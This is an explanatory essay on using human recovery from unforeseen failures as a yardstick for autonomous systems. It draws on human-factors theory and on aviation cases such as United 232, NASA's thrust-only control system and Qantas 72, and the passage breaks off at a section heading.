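# Human Recovery from Novel Failures as a Yardstick for Autonomous Systems

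## Novel failures, recovery and human oversight: the basic ideas

An autonomous system is a machine that carries out a task, such as flying an aircraft or driving a taxi, with little or no human control from moment to moment. Most such systems still involve a person, such as a pilot beside the autopilot, a technician who can advise a stranded car, or an engineer who can halt a software agent. One reason to keep that person is that people sometimes save a system from a failure nobody foresaw. In 1989, for example, United Airlines Flight 232 lost all hydraulic power, but the crew steered with engine thrust alone and most of those on board survived. Anyone who proposes to remove the person must therefore establish what the machine has to demonstrate before it works alone.

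A *novel failure* is one for which neither the designers nor the operators had prepared a procedure. *Recovery* means bringing the system back to a safe state after a failure, even if that means abandoning the original task. For example, an airliner has recovered if it lands after a failure with everyone unhurt, even at an airport other than its destination.

Not every unexpected failure is novel. In *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) start from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) description of unexpected events as "ones which surprise the pilot by violating expectations". An engine failure surprises the crew, but it isn't novel, because they have a checklist for it. Malfunctions are also routine. Chandra, Sparko and Kendra (2023) report in *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures* that an FAA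 working group counted them as a threat to control of the flight path in 20% of normal flights.

### Skill, rule and knowledge

The usual vocabulary for what people do in these situations comes from Jens Rasmussen, who worked at the Risø National Laboratory in Denmark. He had designed a control room for a Danish nuclear reactor and studied how technicians trace faults in electronic circuits, according to the Surfing Complexity blog post *From Rasmussen to Moylan* (2026). His paper *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge; Signals, Signs, and Symbols* (1983) divides human performance into three levels, which *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation* (Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj, 2023) applies to the cockpit.

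*Skill-based performance* is practised routine that needs little or no conscious attention, such as a trained pilot flying by hand in clear weather. *Rule-based performance* means recognising a known problem, such as windshear (a sudden change in the wind), and applying an if-then rule learned in training or from experience. *Knowledge-based performance* means working out a solution from an understanding of the system when no known rule fits. The crew of United 232 had no procedure for flying without hydraulics, so they reasoned about what the engines could still do and tried it. In *Rasmussen*, a University of Glasgow lecture slide, Johnson breaks this process into steps: setting an explicit goal, choosing a plan, trying it and seeing whether it works.

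Novel failures force people to reason at the knowledge-based level, which is hard to do in an emergency. *The Challenge of Aviation Emergency and Abnormal Situations* (Burian, Barshi and Dismukes, 2005) reviews how stress affects thinking. Attention narrows to the most threatening cue, and working memory holds less and for a shorter time. Mental arithmetic suffers, even when the task is just to work out the landing distance on a wet runway. Well-learned motor skills hold up much better. Stress therefore does the most damage to the reasoning that a novel failure requires, so improvised rescues succeed against the odds, and we should not expect them from every competent crew.

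The framework has limits. Chandra and colleagues object that studies which grade pilots against models like Rasmussen's treat the pilot as a lone rational actor, whereas airline pilots work as a team and often face misleading or incomplete information. The framework also doesn't establish what machines can do. Sarter and colleagues expected automation to take over many skill-based tasks and share the rule-based ones, while knowledge-based work stayed with pilots "for the foreseeable future". They made this forecast in 2023, based on commentary about artificial intelligence from 2019 to 2021, so present-day systems still need to be tested in situations where no rule fits.

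### Which emergencies a checklist can cover

While Rasmussen's levels describe the person, Rosemarie Hopf-Weichel and colleagues at Perceptronics, a contractor to the US Air Force, classified the emergencies in 1979. They interviewed military pilots about the decisions an emergency demands and had them sort cards describing different malfunctions. Chandra and colleagues describe the resulting scheme, which has three classes.

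- *Predictable.* Usually a single malfunction, with clear and reliable cues. Once the pilot has recognised it, little remains to decide. The pilot matches a trained set of actions to the situation.
- *Partly predictable.* Designers can foresee the situation but cannot fix the response in advance. One malfunction with ambiguous cues belongs here, and so may several malfunctions together or in sequence, because nobody can train for every combination. The pilot has to judge which procedures apply.
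- *Unpredictable.* Nobody foresaw the malfunction. Its cues may be complex, and even recognisable cues may mislead. No template of actions exists, and the pilot must combine knowledge of several aircraft systems, perhaps adapting an old solution to a problem that no one has met before.

Checklists fully cover only predictable emergencies. In partly predictable emergencies, the crew must choose which parts of the checklists to use and in what order. No checklist is written for unpredictable emergencies, though a crew may still use parts of existing ones. All unpredictable emergencies are novel failures, and so are some partly predictable ones, because two faults that each have a checklist can combine into a situation that has none.

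The Air Force's "Boldface" method had pilots memorise critical actions, printed in bold type in the flight manual, and regularly tested them on these actions. In *Aircrew Emergency Decision Training*, the record of a conference that Perceptronics organised, Lucaccini (1979) describes this method alongside a newer one, Situational Emergency Training, which used scenarios to teach pilots when to modify the memorised response. Hopf-Weichel and colleagues judged that pilots needed both kinds of training.

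A novel failure can become predictable for later crews if the manufacturer writes a procedure for it after an accident. Complexity, however, makes failures harder to predict. Hancock and colleagues argue that advanced aircraft now have so many possible operating states that no one can check them all and write an if-then response to each.

### New to the crew, new to the machine

Developers train a learned system on many examples instead of giving it an ordinary checklist. Training adjusts the system's internal parameters until its outputs fit the examples. The examples come from some range of situations, which statisticians call a distribution. A situation is *out-of-distribution* when it is unlike those the developers used to design, train or test the system. A system may do very well within the distribution and still give poor answers outside it.

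This is different from being absent from the checklist, and a failure can have one property without the other. Suppose a developer trains a flight controller in simulation on many thousands of random combinations of dead engines and jammed control surfaces. A combination that no manual mentions and no pilot has met could still be well within the range of that training. The reverse also happens. A human driver can still recognize a stop sign with a few stickers on it, but by 2019 researchers had shown that such stickers could make an image-recognition system misclassify the sign. Sarter and colleagues use this example.

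Automation that involves no learning can also meet conditions it wasn't designed for. Burian and colleagues describe an MD-81 airliner whose engines took in ice on takeoff in Sweden in 1991. The damaged engines began to surge, which means the airflow through them was disrupted. An automatic feature responded by adding power, which made the surging worse and contributed to the failure of both engines. Neither the pilots nor the airline knew that the feature existed.

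In practice, anyone can also check whether a handbook covers a failure, but a learned system has no such index. How closely a failure resembles the system's training examples is a matter of degree, and depends on which examples the developers included. A test scenario copied from a famous accident is no longer new to a pilot who has studied the accident report, or to software whose training included it. Whether such training amounts to a prepared procedure is arguable, so a fair test should record, for each failure, what the crew and the machine had each been prepared for.

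When an automated system can no longer carry on, it needs a *fallback*, such as stopping or asking for help. It may also pass control to a person in a *handover*, which can be planned or sudden. Bainbridge (1983) used examples from industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* to explain that how good a fallback can be depends on the process. Where shutting down is simple and inexpensive, the system should shut itself down. An aircraft can't shut down in the air, so someone or something has to stabilise it.

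The time available to respond matters just as much. If the process can safely run on for several minutes, a person can work out what is wrong and act. If a failure develops within seconds, Bainbridge called for a reliable automatic response, whatever the cost. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge concluded that nobody should build the process.

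### Operating, approving and overseeing

"Keeping a human in the loop" can refer to any of three jobs. An *operator* runs the system directly and decides each action. An *approver* accepts or refuses actions the machine proposes. An *overseer* watches an automated system and can correct, stop or overrule it. The machine's action waits if an approver is inattentive, but goes ahead if an overseer is.

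One person may do all of these jobs within an hour. An airline pilot flies the takeoff by hand, accepts a new route that the flight computer proposes, and then watches the autopilot follow it. A proposal to "remove the human" may eliminate one job and leave another in place, so the safety case has to specify which job the proposal eliminates.

Bainbridge doubted that human approval of a computer's decisions is a strong safeguard. If engineers can fully specify a decision, a computer will make it faster than a person can and take more factors into account, so the person cannot check it in real time and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. But if engineers installed the computer because human judgement was inadequate for the task, it is unclear on what basis the person can judge the result. A person can follow the computer's reasoning only if it uses methods and a pace that people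 can follow, even where faster methods exist. Bainbridge also cited a 1980 study by Ephrath in which computer aid made overall performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

Overseeing has a different weakness. Laboratory studies of vigilance going back to 1950 had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An alarm can replace the human monitor, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems should fail obviously.

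### Bainbridge's ironies

Designers often regard the operator as unreliable and try to automate as much of the operator's work as possible. The operator is left with the tasks that designers could not work out how to automate, including handling abnormal conditions. As a result, the operator has to deal with the hardest cases without the daily practice that the easy ones used to provide.

Bainbridge describes several ways in which monitoring leaves operators less prepared to take over. Manual skills, especially fine timing, decay without use, so a former expert who has spent years monitoring may handle the controls like a beginner. Operators can readily recall their knowledge of the process only if they use it often. They also need time to understand its current state. Operators of manually run plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the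 process. A sudden handover doesn't allow time for this and may also startle the operator. Yet operators take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

Training helps only partly, because no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody knows about. Bainbridge therefore recommended teaching operators general strategies and giving them practice in solving problems. She found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence. Long afterwards, airline training had much the same flaw. Burian and colleagues reported in 2005 that crews rarely, if ever, met a situation in the simulator that had no checklist.

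Pilots can forget even the responses they have memorised. Chandra and colleagues describe a 2005 study by Au, who seated 16 Boeing 737 pilots in front of a poster of a flight deck and talked them through failures without telling them that it was a test of memory. The pilots had trouble identifying the failures and choosing the right procedure, and they left out steps or did them in the wrong order. Au reported that airline pilots studied their memorised responses only before a proficiency check every six or twelve months. The military pilots of the 1970s had reviewed theirs at least three times a month.

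*Ironies of Automation* is a short paper based on a handful of studies, mostly of process plants, and it does not measure how much automation reduces people's ability to recover from failures. Later work reaches similar conclusions. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* looked at three fields and found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies persisted. In *Solving the Brittleness Problem*, Mohrmann (2026) sees a growing distance between modern crews and their aircraft as the aircraft become more complex and the crews less able to adapt.

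The argument supports two opposite policies. Bainbridge concluded that operators need more practice and better displays, and that the most successful automation may require the most spending on training because it so seldom needs help. But if automation steadily erodes people's ability to step in, they are also a weaker safeguard than the famous rescues suggest, and a machine has a lower standard to meet. Only evidence about how often people do recover from failures can decide between the two policies.

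### What a yardstick needs

Such evidence begins with a defined set of failures, chosen before anyone looks at the outcomes. Using celebrated rescues will make people look better at recovery than they are, because each case was selected for a human success. Simulated failures may similarly overstate a machine's ability if its developers trained it on the same simulator.

The next step is to count both successes and failures. The *recovery rate* is the share of the defined set that ends in a safe state. Burian and colleagues show that counting is useful but takes care. They reviewed 107 reports of emergencies and abnormal situations from a US aviation reporting system. Twenty-two were "textbook" cases, generally a single malfunction for which crews had a good checklist and plenty of simulator practice. Crews handled 19 of these well, but only 6 of the other 85.

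The figure of 6 in 85 measures how well emergencies were handled, not how often aircraft recovered. The reviewers also marked a case down for poor checklists or for mistakes by people outside the cockpit, and an aircraft could land safely after a badly handled emergency. Emergencies in the air rarely end in accidents, so the share that reached a safe state must have been far higher. However, the sample overrepresents recoveries, since crews who die file no reports.

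The last requirement is to compare systems facing the same failures. The 107 reports compare kinds of emergency, all with a crew on board, so they cannot show how an aircraft without a crew would have fared. The comparison should be between whole arrangements, such as two pilots with an autopilot and one pilot with better automation, because a person's chance of recovery depends on what the machine displays and when it hands over control.

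Recovery is also only part of safety. People cause some failures and repair others, so a machine that recovers less often could still be safer if it gets into trouble much less often. Regulators ask for an *equivalent level of safety*, meaning that a new way of operating must be at least as safe as the one it replaces. Anyone proposing to remove the crew therefore has to count the emergencies that crews cause as well as those they resolve.

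## United Airlines 232 and flying with engine thrust alone

United Airlines Flight 232 left Denver for Chicago on the afternoon of 19 July 1989 with 296 people aboard. The aircraft, a McDonnell Douglas DC-10, had one engine under each wing and a third in the tail. Its pilots used hydraulic pressure to move the control surfaces, the hinged panels that pitch and roll an aircraft. Any one of the DC-10's three separate hydraulic systems could keep it under control, but if all three failed, the pilots had no normal way to steer.

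The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *United Airlines Flight 232* (1990) traced the accident to the fan disk, a titanium hub that holds the blades at the front of the tail engine. The metal had contained a brittle flaw since its manufacture, and a crack grew from the flaw over about 15,500 flights. The crack was already about half an inch long when United last inspected the disk, 760 flights before the accident, but the inspectors missed it. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was United's failure to take enough account of human limitations in its inspection procedures, so people helped to cause the failure that the crew had to deal with.

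### The flight

At 3:16 pm, about an hour after takeoff, the crew heard a bang and felt the aircraft shudder. The disk had burst, and fragments cut the pipes of two hydraulic systems in the tail. The break-up also tore away parts of the third system that were on or beside the engine, and the fluid drained from all three.

The crew saw that the tail engine had failed and were going through the checklist for shutting it down when the flight engineer noticed that the hydraulic gauges read zero. The first officer reported that the aircraft was descending in a right turn and that he could not control it. Captain Al Haynes took over and got no response either. He reduced the thrust of the left engine, and the wings began to level.

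The crew had no checklist for a total loss of hydraulics, because the manufacturer, the FAA and United had all considered it too unlikely to need a procedure. The closest simulator exercise was the failure of two of the three hydraulic systems, which left the pilots with working controls. United's maintenance staff could offer no useful advice by radio. The crew had to work out how the damaged aircraft behaved while they were flying it.

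Dennis Fitch, an off-duty United instructor travelling in first class, offered to help. Haynes invited him to the cockpit, then sent him back to the cabin to look at the wings. Fitch saw that the main control surfaces were not moving. He then took over the throttles, one in each hand, because the two remaining engines needed different settings. The damaged aircraft kept turning right. Burcham, Fullerton and Maine estimate in their NASA report *Manual Manipulation of Engine Throttles for Emergency Flight Control* (2004) that the right engine had to give about twice the thrust of the left to hold a straight course.

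The failure was less new to Fitch, who was on the flight by luck, than to the others. He had studied the 1985 crash of Japan Air Lines Flight 123, which also lost all its hydraulics, and had practised similar situations in a simulator.

Air traffic controllers expected the aircraft to land at Sioux City, Iowa, on a runway almost 9,000 feet long. It came out of its turns facing a different runway, which was closed and only 6,600 feet long. Left turns were so difficult that Haynes continued towards it. In the last 20 seconds the aircraft averaged 215 knots and came down at 1,620 feet a minute, whereas a safe landing required about 140 knots and 300 feet a minute. About 100 feet above the ground, the nose and the right wing dropped. At that rate of descent the crew had less than four seconds left. The right wingtip hit first, 44 minutes after the engine failed, and the aircraft rolled over,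 broke up and burned.

The accident killed 112 people, and the other 184 aboard survived. The NTSB counts 111 deaths because its rules classed a passenger who died 31 days later as seriously injured. The aircraft never reached a safe state, so the flight was not a recovery, although it is famous as a rescue. If the crew had not learned to steer with the engines, everyone aboard would almost certainly have died. A recovery rate that counts only safe landings would be the same in either case, so a fair comparison of crews and machines should also count survivors.

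### How thrust steers an aircraft

When Haynes reduced the left engine's thrust, the right engine pushed the nose to the left. The aircraft was then moving slightly sideways through the air, which pilots call a sideslip. An airliner's wings are angled upwards and swept back, so in a sideslip the windward wing produces more lift. Here that was the right wing, so it rose and the aircraft rolled left. The bank would in time have turned the aircraft left.

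NASA measured the effect on the MD-11, a later airliner with the same three-engine layout. *Development and Flight Test of an Augmented Thrust-Only Flight Control System* (Burcham, Maine et al., 1996) describes a test at 220 knots in which the pilot set the two wing-engine throttles 10 degrees apart. This created a thrust difference of about 20,000 lb, and the aircraft rolled at an average of 1.5 degrees a second. At that rate, a 15-degree bank takes ten seconds. The engines also lagged the throttles by about a second.

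Uneven thrust tends to set off a second motion called Dutch roll, in which the aircraft's tail swings from side to side as its wings rock, with each cycle lasting six to eight seconds. Pilots who try to stop it with the throttles often make it worse, because the engines respond too late. In 2004, Burcham and colleagues advised pilots to keep differences in thrust small and let the motion die away.

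Climbing and descending are harder to control. If the surfaces on the tail are stuck, the aircraft has one speed, the trim speed, at which its lift equals its weight. Adding thrust makes the aircraft climb and hardly changes its average speed. Engines under the wings help because they push from below the centre of gravity and tip the nose up. Engines mounted high on the tail push the nose down before the aircraft eventually climbs. In a Learjet with such engines, NASA found that raising the nose by 5 degrees took 21 seconds.

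A change in thrust also sets off the *phugoid*, a slow exchange of height for speed. If the aircraft is flying slower than its trim speed, it has too little lift, so it descends and speeds up. It then passes the trim speed, gains too much lift and climbs, which slows it down again.

A textbook approximation shows how long each cycle takes. Suppose that thrust and drag cancel out, and let V₀ be the trim speed, V the current speed, g the acceleration due to gravity and z the height above the average path. The aircraft trades height for speed, so V² = V₀² − 2gz. Lift varies with the square of speed, so the upward acceleration is g(V²/V₀² − 1), which equals −2g²z/V₀². A weight on a spring obeys the same kind of equation, and the period is

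T = √2 × π × V₀ / g.

At 215 knots, or about 111 metres a second, the calculated period is 50 seconds. The NTSB put the period for a large jet at about a minute.

A pilot with working controls can stop a phugoid so easily that it goes unnoticed. When the controls have failed, a swing of only 5 knots either side of the trim speed changes the rate of descent by about 500 feet a minute each way. Aviation Today (2004) describes the remedy as adding thrust as the nose falls and reducing it as the nose rises. The pilot has to judge the size and timing of each change, then reverse it before it starts the next swing.

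On Flight 232, Fitch had to control the phugoid, the bank and the constant pull to the right with the same two levers. The NTSB calculated that a manoeuvre made with thrust could take 20 to 40 seconds to take effect, so any correction needed at touchdown had to begin at least that long before. When the wing dropped at 100 feet, nobody could have corrected it in time. The crew could not slow down for landing either. The position of the tail surfaces had fixed the trim speed, and the flaps, which let an aircraft fly more slowly, needed hydraulic pressure.

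### Attempts to repeat the landing

After the accident, the NTSB had pilots fly the same emergency in a DC-10 simulator to find out whether crews could learn to land without hydraulics. Engineers checked the simulator against data from the flight recorder. The pilots included airline captains, instructors and test pilots. They could control the speed, direction, rate of descent or touchdown point separately, but controlling them all at once was virtually impossible. The NTSB called landing at a chosen point and speed "a highly random event". It concluded that training would not help, that the damaged DC-10 could not have landed successfully on a runway, and that the crew's performance "greatly exceeded reasonable expectations".

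The NTSB concluded that nobody could have landed that aircraft safely, and Haynes's crew did not do so either. It described the results of these trials in words, without giving a success rate, so we can't use them to estimate how often another crew would have saved as many people. Popular accounts nevertheless take the trials as proof that only the crew of Flight 232 could have done what they did.

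NASA also tested throttle-only flight in other aircraft. One of its pilots made four such approaches in flight in an MD-11, and one looked good enough for a survivable landing. In a Boeing 747 simulator, Boeing's chief 747 pilot, who had never tried the technique, hit the ground a mile short of the runway at 3,500 feet a minute. The United instructor who had been aboard Flight 232 tried the same simulator eight years after the crash. He lined up well, but despite his experience he was still 600 feet up when he reached the runway, and he abandoned the approach.

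But practice helps, so the NTSB's judgement that the skill is "not trainable" probably shouldn't be extended beyond the damaged DC-10. NASA's most experienced throttle pilot could still make survivable landings in the 747 simulator after at least a year without practice. Sharing the work also helps. In a simulator of the C-17, a four-engine military transport, one pilot controlled pitch with the inner engines while another controlled roll with the outer pair, and after some practice they made three safe landings in a row. However, these were test pilots who had time to learn on an undamaged aircraft. In the 1996 report, Burcham and colleagues found it "exceedingly difficult" to make a safe runway landing by hand in any aircraft tested, although pilots could keep all of them in the air and point them roughly where they wanted.

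Some simulators made the task look too easy. After a little practice, pilots could land NASA's simulated F-15 fighter with the throttles alone, but the real F-15 was much harder to control. The simulator left out several effects of thrust, including a tendency for the nose to drop when the pilot added power. Engineers spent two years correcting it. Simulators of airliners matched their aircraft better. Anyone who measures recovery in a simulator, whether by a crew or by software, needs some flights in the real aircraft to check the result.

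### Other aircraft that lost their controls

On 12 August 1985, a badly repaired bulkhead at the back of the cabin gave way as Japan Air Lines Flight 123, a Boeing 747, was climbing out of Tokyo. The escaping air destroyed all four hydraulic systems and most of the vertical tail fin. The crew kept the aircraft flying for over 30 minutes but could not control its direction or height well enough to land, and it hit a mountain, killing 520 people.

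The two crews are hard to compare because their aircraft were in different states. The DC-10 still had its fin, which keeps an aircraft pointing into the airflow. The 747 had lost most of its fin, and Dutch roll and phugoid continued together. However, its crew had all four engines and electrically powered flaps, which the crew of Flight 232 lacked. The crew of Flight 232 also had good afternoon visibility, flat country around them and a fourth pilot who knew about the 747 crash. Two flights are too few to show how much each of these differences mattered.

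In November 2003 a missile hit a DHL Airbus A300 freighter as it climbed out of Baghdad in daylight. The missile damaged the left wing and started a fire, and the aircraft lost all its hydraulics, but both engines still worked. According to the 2004 account by Burcham and colleagues, the crew made one low pass over the airport, went around and flew a straight approach of 20 miles. They landed heavily and ran off the runway into soft sand, but none of them was hurt, so this was a recovery, unlike Flight 232.

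Several things besides skill helped the crew. They had attended a talk by Haynes, so they already knew they could steer with the throttles. The A300's engines are also well placed for pitching the nose up and down. The damaged left wing produced less lift, but it was also losing fuel, and the reduced weight helped keep the aircraft balanced.

Two accidents to the B-52, an eight-engine US bomber, show the effect of preparation more clearly. In 1974 one lost the hydraulics in its tail, and its crew used the throttles and airbrakes to control its pitch. It hit the ground on the downswing of a phugoid and broke apart, though all eight crew members survived. The Air Force then made test flights and wrote a procedure. When another B-52 had the same hydraulic failure in 1981, its crew followed the procedure and landed hard enough to crack the fuselage, but nobody was hurt and the Air Force repaired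 the aircraft.

Design can matter more than skill or preparation. In 1981 the tail engine of a Lockheed L-1011, a three-engine airliner much like the DC-10, threw out its fan and disabled three of the plane's four hydraulic systems. The crew landed safely using the fourth.

The most recent case is Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243, an Embraer 190 flying from Baku to Grozny on 25 December 2024. It crashed near Aktau, killing 38 of the 67 people aboard. The news site Вести.UZ reports in *Москва и Баку закрыли тему крушения самолёта AZAL* (2026) that the accidental firing of an air-defence system caused the crash, and that Russia and Azerbaijan have settled on compensation. The settlement does not establish which controls the crew had left or how far they relied on thrust. Until those facts are clear, the survival of 29 people is weak evidence about throttle-only flying. A list of famous flights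 like these also cannot give a recovery rate.

### NASA's automatic version

NASA's Dryden Flight Research Center in California began investigating throttle-only control in a simulator in 1989. In a 1991 paper, Burcham, Fullerton and Gilyard reported that landing by moving the throttles by hand was extremely difficult even in simulators. Pilots did much better when a computer turned their ordinary stick movements into throttle commands. NASA built this into a system called Propulsion-Controlled Aircraft (PCA) and tested it on an F-15 in 1993 and an MD-11 in 1995.

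On the MD-11, the pilot used the existing autopilot controls, turning a thumbwheel to set the angle of climb or descent and a knob to set the direction over the ground. The computer handled each command in turn.

- For climb and descent, it compared the chosen angle with the measured one and changed the thrust of both wing engines equally. It also measured how fast the nose was rising or falling, so that it could stop a phugoid before it grew.
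- For direction, it converted the error into a bank angle of no more than 20 degrees and used unequal thrust to reach it. Measurements of how fast the aircraft was rolling and turning allowed it to damp the Dutch roll.

The computer also kept the wing engines away from very low power, where they respond slowly. The tail engine usually idled, though the pilot could use it to adjust the speed.

Much of the computer's advantage came from these rate measurements. A pilot typically makes a small throttle change and waits until the aircraft visibly responds, and the aircraft then overshoots. The computer made a large change and reversed most of it almost immediately. In 2004 Burcham and colleagues suggested that pilots might imitate these short pulses, although nobody had yet studied the method in detail in flight.

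The system needed only new software in the MD-11's existing computers, but it took three years to develop. The first version worked on a simplified mathematical model but performed poorly in the full simulator, mainly because real engines do not respond evenly across their range. In flight, PCA held the chosen angle to within a few tenths of a degree and held altitude to within 20 feet. Turning was sluggish, with a 5-degree change of direction taking 22 seconds at first and 17 after engineers adjusted the software. Pilots needed three or four approaches in turbulence before they could line up with the runway consistently.

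The MD-11 made its first PCA landing at Edwards Air Force Base. At 30 feet it was descending faster than intended, so a safety pilot briefly used the normal controls to raise the nose. The second landing needed no such help, and the aircraft touched down on the centreline while descending at 4 feet a second, compared with 27 feet a second when Flight 232 hit the ground.

NASA then connected PCA to the instrument landing system, the radio beams that guide aircraft to a runway. This removed the pilot's difficulty with lining up, and the MD-11 made two hands-off landings, touching down a foot from the centreline in one of them. According to the 1996 report by Burcham and colleagues, the aircraft flew about 30 hours of tests, more than 25 of them under PCA, and 16 visiting pilots tried the system (20 according to the 2004 report). The visiting pilots also flew for a few minutes by moving the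 throttles by hand, and all of them found it hard to avoid a phugoid, even when they began in steady, level flight.

This is good evidence that a computer can control an aircraft with thrust better than most pilots can, but it doesn't show that PCA would have saved Flight 232. During the landings the MD-11's hydraulics were working, although the pilots left the controls alone, and the crew had already set the flaps and tail for a slow approach. The hands-off landings also took place in nearly ideal weather. NASA tested PCA with all the hydraulics switched off, but only at altitude. In that test the loose control surfaces changed the aircraft's speed in the opposite direction to the simulator's prediction, but PCA still kept the aircraft under control. It also did so with the rudder set 1.5 degrees off centre, a milder fault than the damage to Flight 232's DC-10.

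PCA also addressed a much narrower problem than the one the crew of Flight 232 faced. NASA's engineers designed it knowing that the hydraulics could fail and that thrust could replace them, so the failure was no longer novel. A pilot still had to recognise the problem, switch the system on and choose where to go. An aircraft without a crew would need software to do those tasks too, and the MD-11 tests did not examine whether any software could.

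### Why airlines did not adopt it

By 2004 no aircraft carried PCA, according to Burcham and colleagues, and no production airliner appears to have adopted it since. The main obstacle was the modification it required. The MD-11 needed only new software, but that software had to give the flight computer full command of the engines, which it could previously adjust by about 5%. Older aircraft without electronic engine controls would also have needed new equipment.

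NASA tried to make adoption easier. Burcham, Kaneshige and colleagues (1999) studied simpler versions, called PCA Ultralite, in which the aircraft's existing automatic throttle handled some of the control and the pilot steered by setting the engines to different thrust levels. Some of these versions worked well in simulators. NASA also patented a thrust-based control method and offered licences to manufacturers, according to Tech Briefs' *Advances in Thrust-Based Emergency Control of an Airplane*.

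Meanwhile, engineers had found a cheaper way to deal with the failure on Flight 232. McDonnell Douglas designed a valve that closes when a hydraulic system starts to lose fluid, cutting off the pipes in the tail and preserving the rest of the system. With the valve, a DC-10 with the same damage would keep enough control of its wings and tail to fly. The FAA ordered airlines to fit it to every DC-10 by July 1991, and the manufacturer built it into the MD-11. According to the pilots' website Code7700, the 747 was given fuses that stop a broken pipe from draining its hydraulic system. These changes probably weakened the case for PCA by making airliners less likely to need it.

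A valve that isolates the tail would not stop fluid escaping from a wing, where the missile hit the DHL freighter. Defense Daily reported that the attack had revived interest in PCA. But since no aircraft had the system, the 2004 NASA report gave pilots a ten-step guide to making a survivable landing by working the throttles by hand.

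## Qantas 72 and Qantas 32: wrong commands and too many alarms

The crew of Flight 232 could tell that their controls had failed because the aircraft did not respond. On two later Qantas flights, the crews had to work out which parts of a mostly working aircraft they could still trust. In 2008, the flight computers of an Airbus A330 put it into a dive because of false data. In 2010, an engine burst on an Airbus A380, cut about 650 wires and set off a long stream of alerts. An FAA-funded study has since used both flights as cases.

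### How two spikes became a dive

On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth, with 315 people aboard, when its nose suddenly dropped. It dropped again less than three minutes later. In the first dive, almost everyone who was not strapped in hit the ceiling. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously.

On an A330, the pilot's sidestick sends requests to computers, which move the control surfaces. The computers depend partly on measurements of the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses lift, so the computers push the nose down to prevent this. (Faulty angle-of-attack data also played a part in the later Boeing 737 MAX crashes.) In normal cruise, an A330's angle of attack is 2 or 3 degrees.

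Three separate units supply the angle. *In-flight upset 154 km west of Learmonth, WA* (Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), 2011) describes how the flight computers combined the three values. In simplified form, they followed four rules.

1. Normally, use the average of units 1 and 2, and limit how fast this value can change.
2. If unit 1 or unit 2 strays too far from the middle one of the three readings, ignore the current readings and use the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
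3. If a unit stays wrong for more than one second, reject it for the rest of the flight.
4. When the 1.2 seconds are over, accept the current average once, without comparing the readings or limiting the change. Then go back to rule 1.

These rules dealt with a reading that jumped and stayed wrong, a reading that drifted, and a single *spike* (a false reading that lasts less than a second). But under rule 4, the computers accepted a second spike as genuine if it was present exactly when the 1.2 seconds ran out.

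The table works through the first dive, using the values from Airbus's simulation of it. The length of the first spike is illustrative.

| Time since first spike began | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Value the computers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° (average) |
| 0 s | 50.6° | 2.3° | 2.3° (remembered) |
| 0.5 s | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° (remembered) |
| 1.2 s | 50.6° | 2.3° | about 26° (average, unchecked) |
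| 1.6 s | 2.3° | 2.3° | falling gradually from about 26° |

The first spike was too short for rule 3 to reject unit 1. At 1.2 seconds, the computers averaged 50.6 and 2.3 degrees and got about 26 degrees. When the second spike ended, the limit in rule 1, meant to soften sudden errors, slowed the false value's return to normal.

Two automatic functions reacted to the 26 degrees. High angle-of-attack protection, which prevents stalls, moved the elevators (the tail surfaces that pitch the aircraft) by 4 degrees. Anti pitch-up compensation, which counters a tendency for the nose to rise at high speed, added 6 degrees. The captain pulled back on the sidestick almost immediately, but the two functions overrode the sidestick for about 1.8 seconds. The aircraft pitched 8.4 degrees nose-down before it responded normally, and it lost 690 feet in all.

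The second dive required a more complicated pattern of at least four spikes. By then the flight computers had detected disagreements in their own calculations. During the dive they switched to a simpler mode without high angle-of-attack protection, which made the dive milder. The other function works only above Mach 0.65 with the flaps and landing gear up, so slowing down to land removed that danger too.

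Unit 1 caused the spikes by attaching the value of one measurement to the label of another and marking the result as valid. Investigators never established what triggered this. They knew of only three cases in 128 million hours of operation, and Flight 72 was the only one in which the fault made an aircraft dive.

### What the crew could do about it

The bad data began two minutes before the first dive. The autopilot disconnected, and the captain began flying by hand. Alarms warned that the aircraft was about to stall and that it was flying too fast, and the speed and altitude on the captain's display fluctuated. He saw that the first officer's display and the standby instruments were steady, so he used those instead.

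This was good reasoning, but it did not protect the aircraft. Only switching off the part of unit 1 that handles air data would have prevented the first dive, and the crew received no message to do so. The unit had reported a fault only in its other part, which tracks the aircraft's position and motion. After the first dive, the crew followed the instruction for that fault and switched the captain's display to another unit. The flight computers kept using unit 1, and the second dive came less than a minute and a half later. The ATSB judged that nobody could reasonably have expected the crew to find the right switch, since nothing they knew about the aircraft linked a bad display to the flight controls.

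Two other Qantas crews had the same fault. In 2006, on the same aircraft, the crew switched off the air data from unit 1 after about 30 minutes, when they noticed a fault light flickering. In December 2008, two months after the dives, another crew had a new procedure from Airbus and switched it off in 28 seconds. As with the two B-52s, the crew with a procedure did much better than the crews that had to work out what to do.

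The crew of Flight 72 also reduced the harm. The captain pulled moderately on the sidestick, and an excessive pull would have thrown people about more violently. The crew told everyone to stay strapped in, and kept the cabin crew in their seats even though injured passengers needed help. They diverted to Learmonth, the nearest suitable airport, and landed 50 minutes after the first dive. The captain flew by hand all the way, descending cautiously in wide turns in case the nose dropped again.

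The crew also distrusted equipment that was working. The aircraft's second autopilot relied mainly on unit 2, which was working correctly. The captain engaged it for 15 seconds and then disconnected it, as the procedure for unreliable airspeed required, and the crew did not try it again. Using it would have reduced the captain's workload, although it would have disconnected in any further dive. The ATSB considered the crew's caution understandable.

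### Why ranking the alerts did not help

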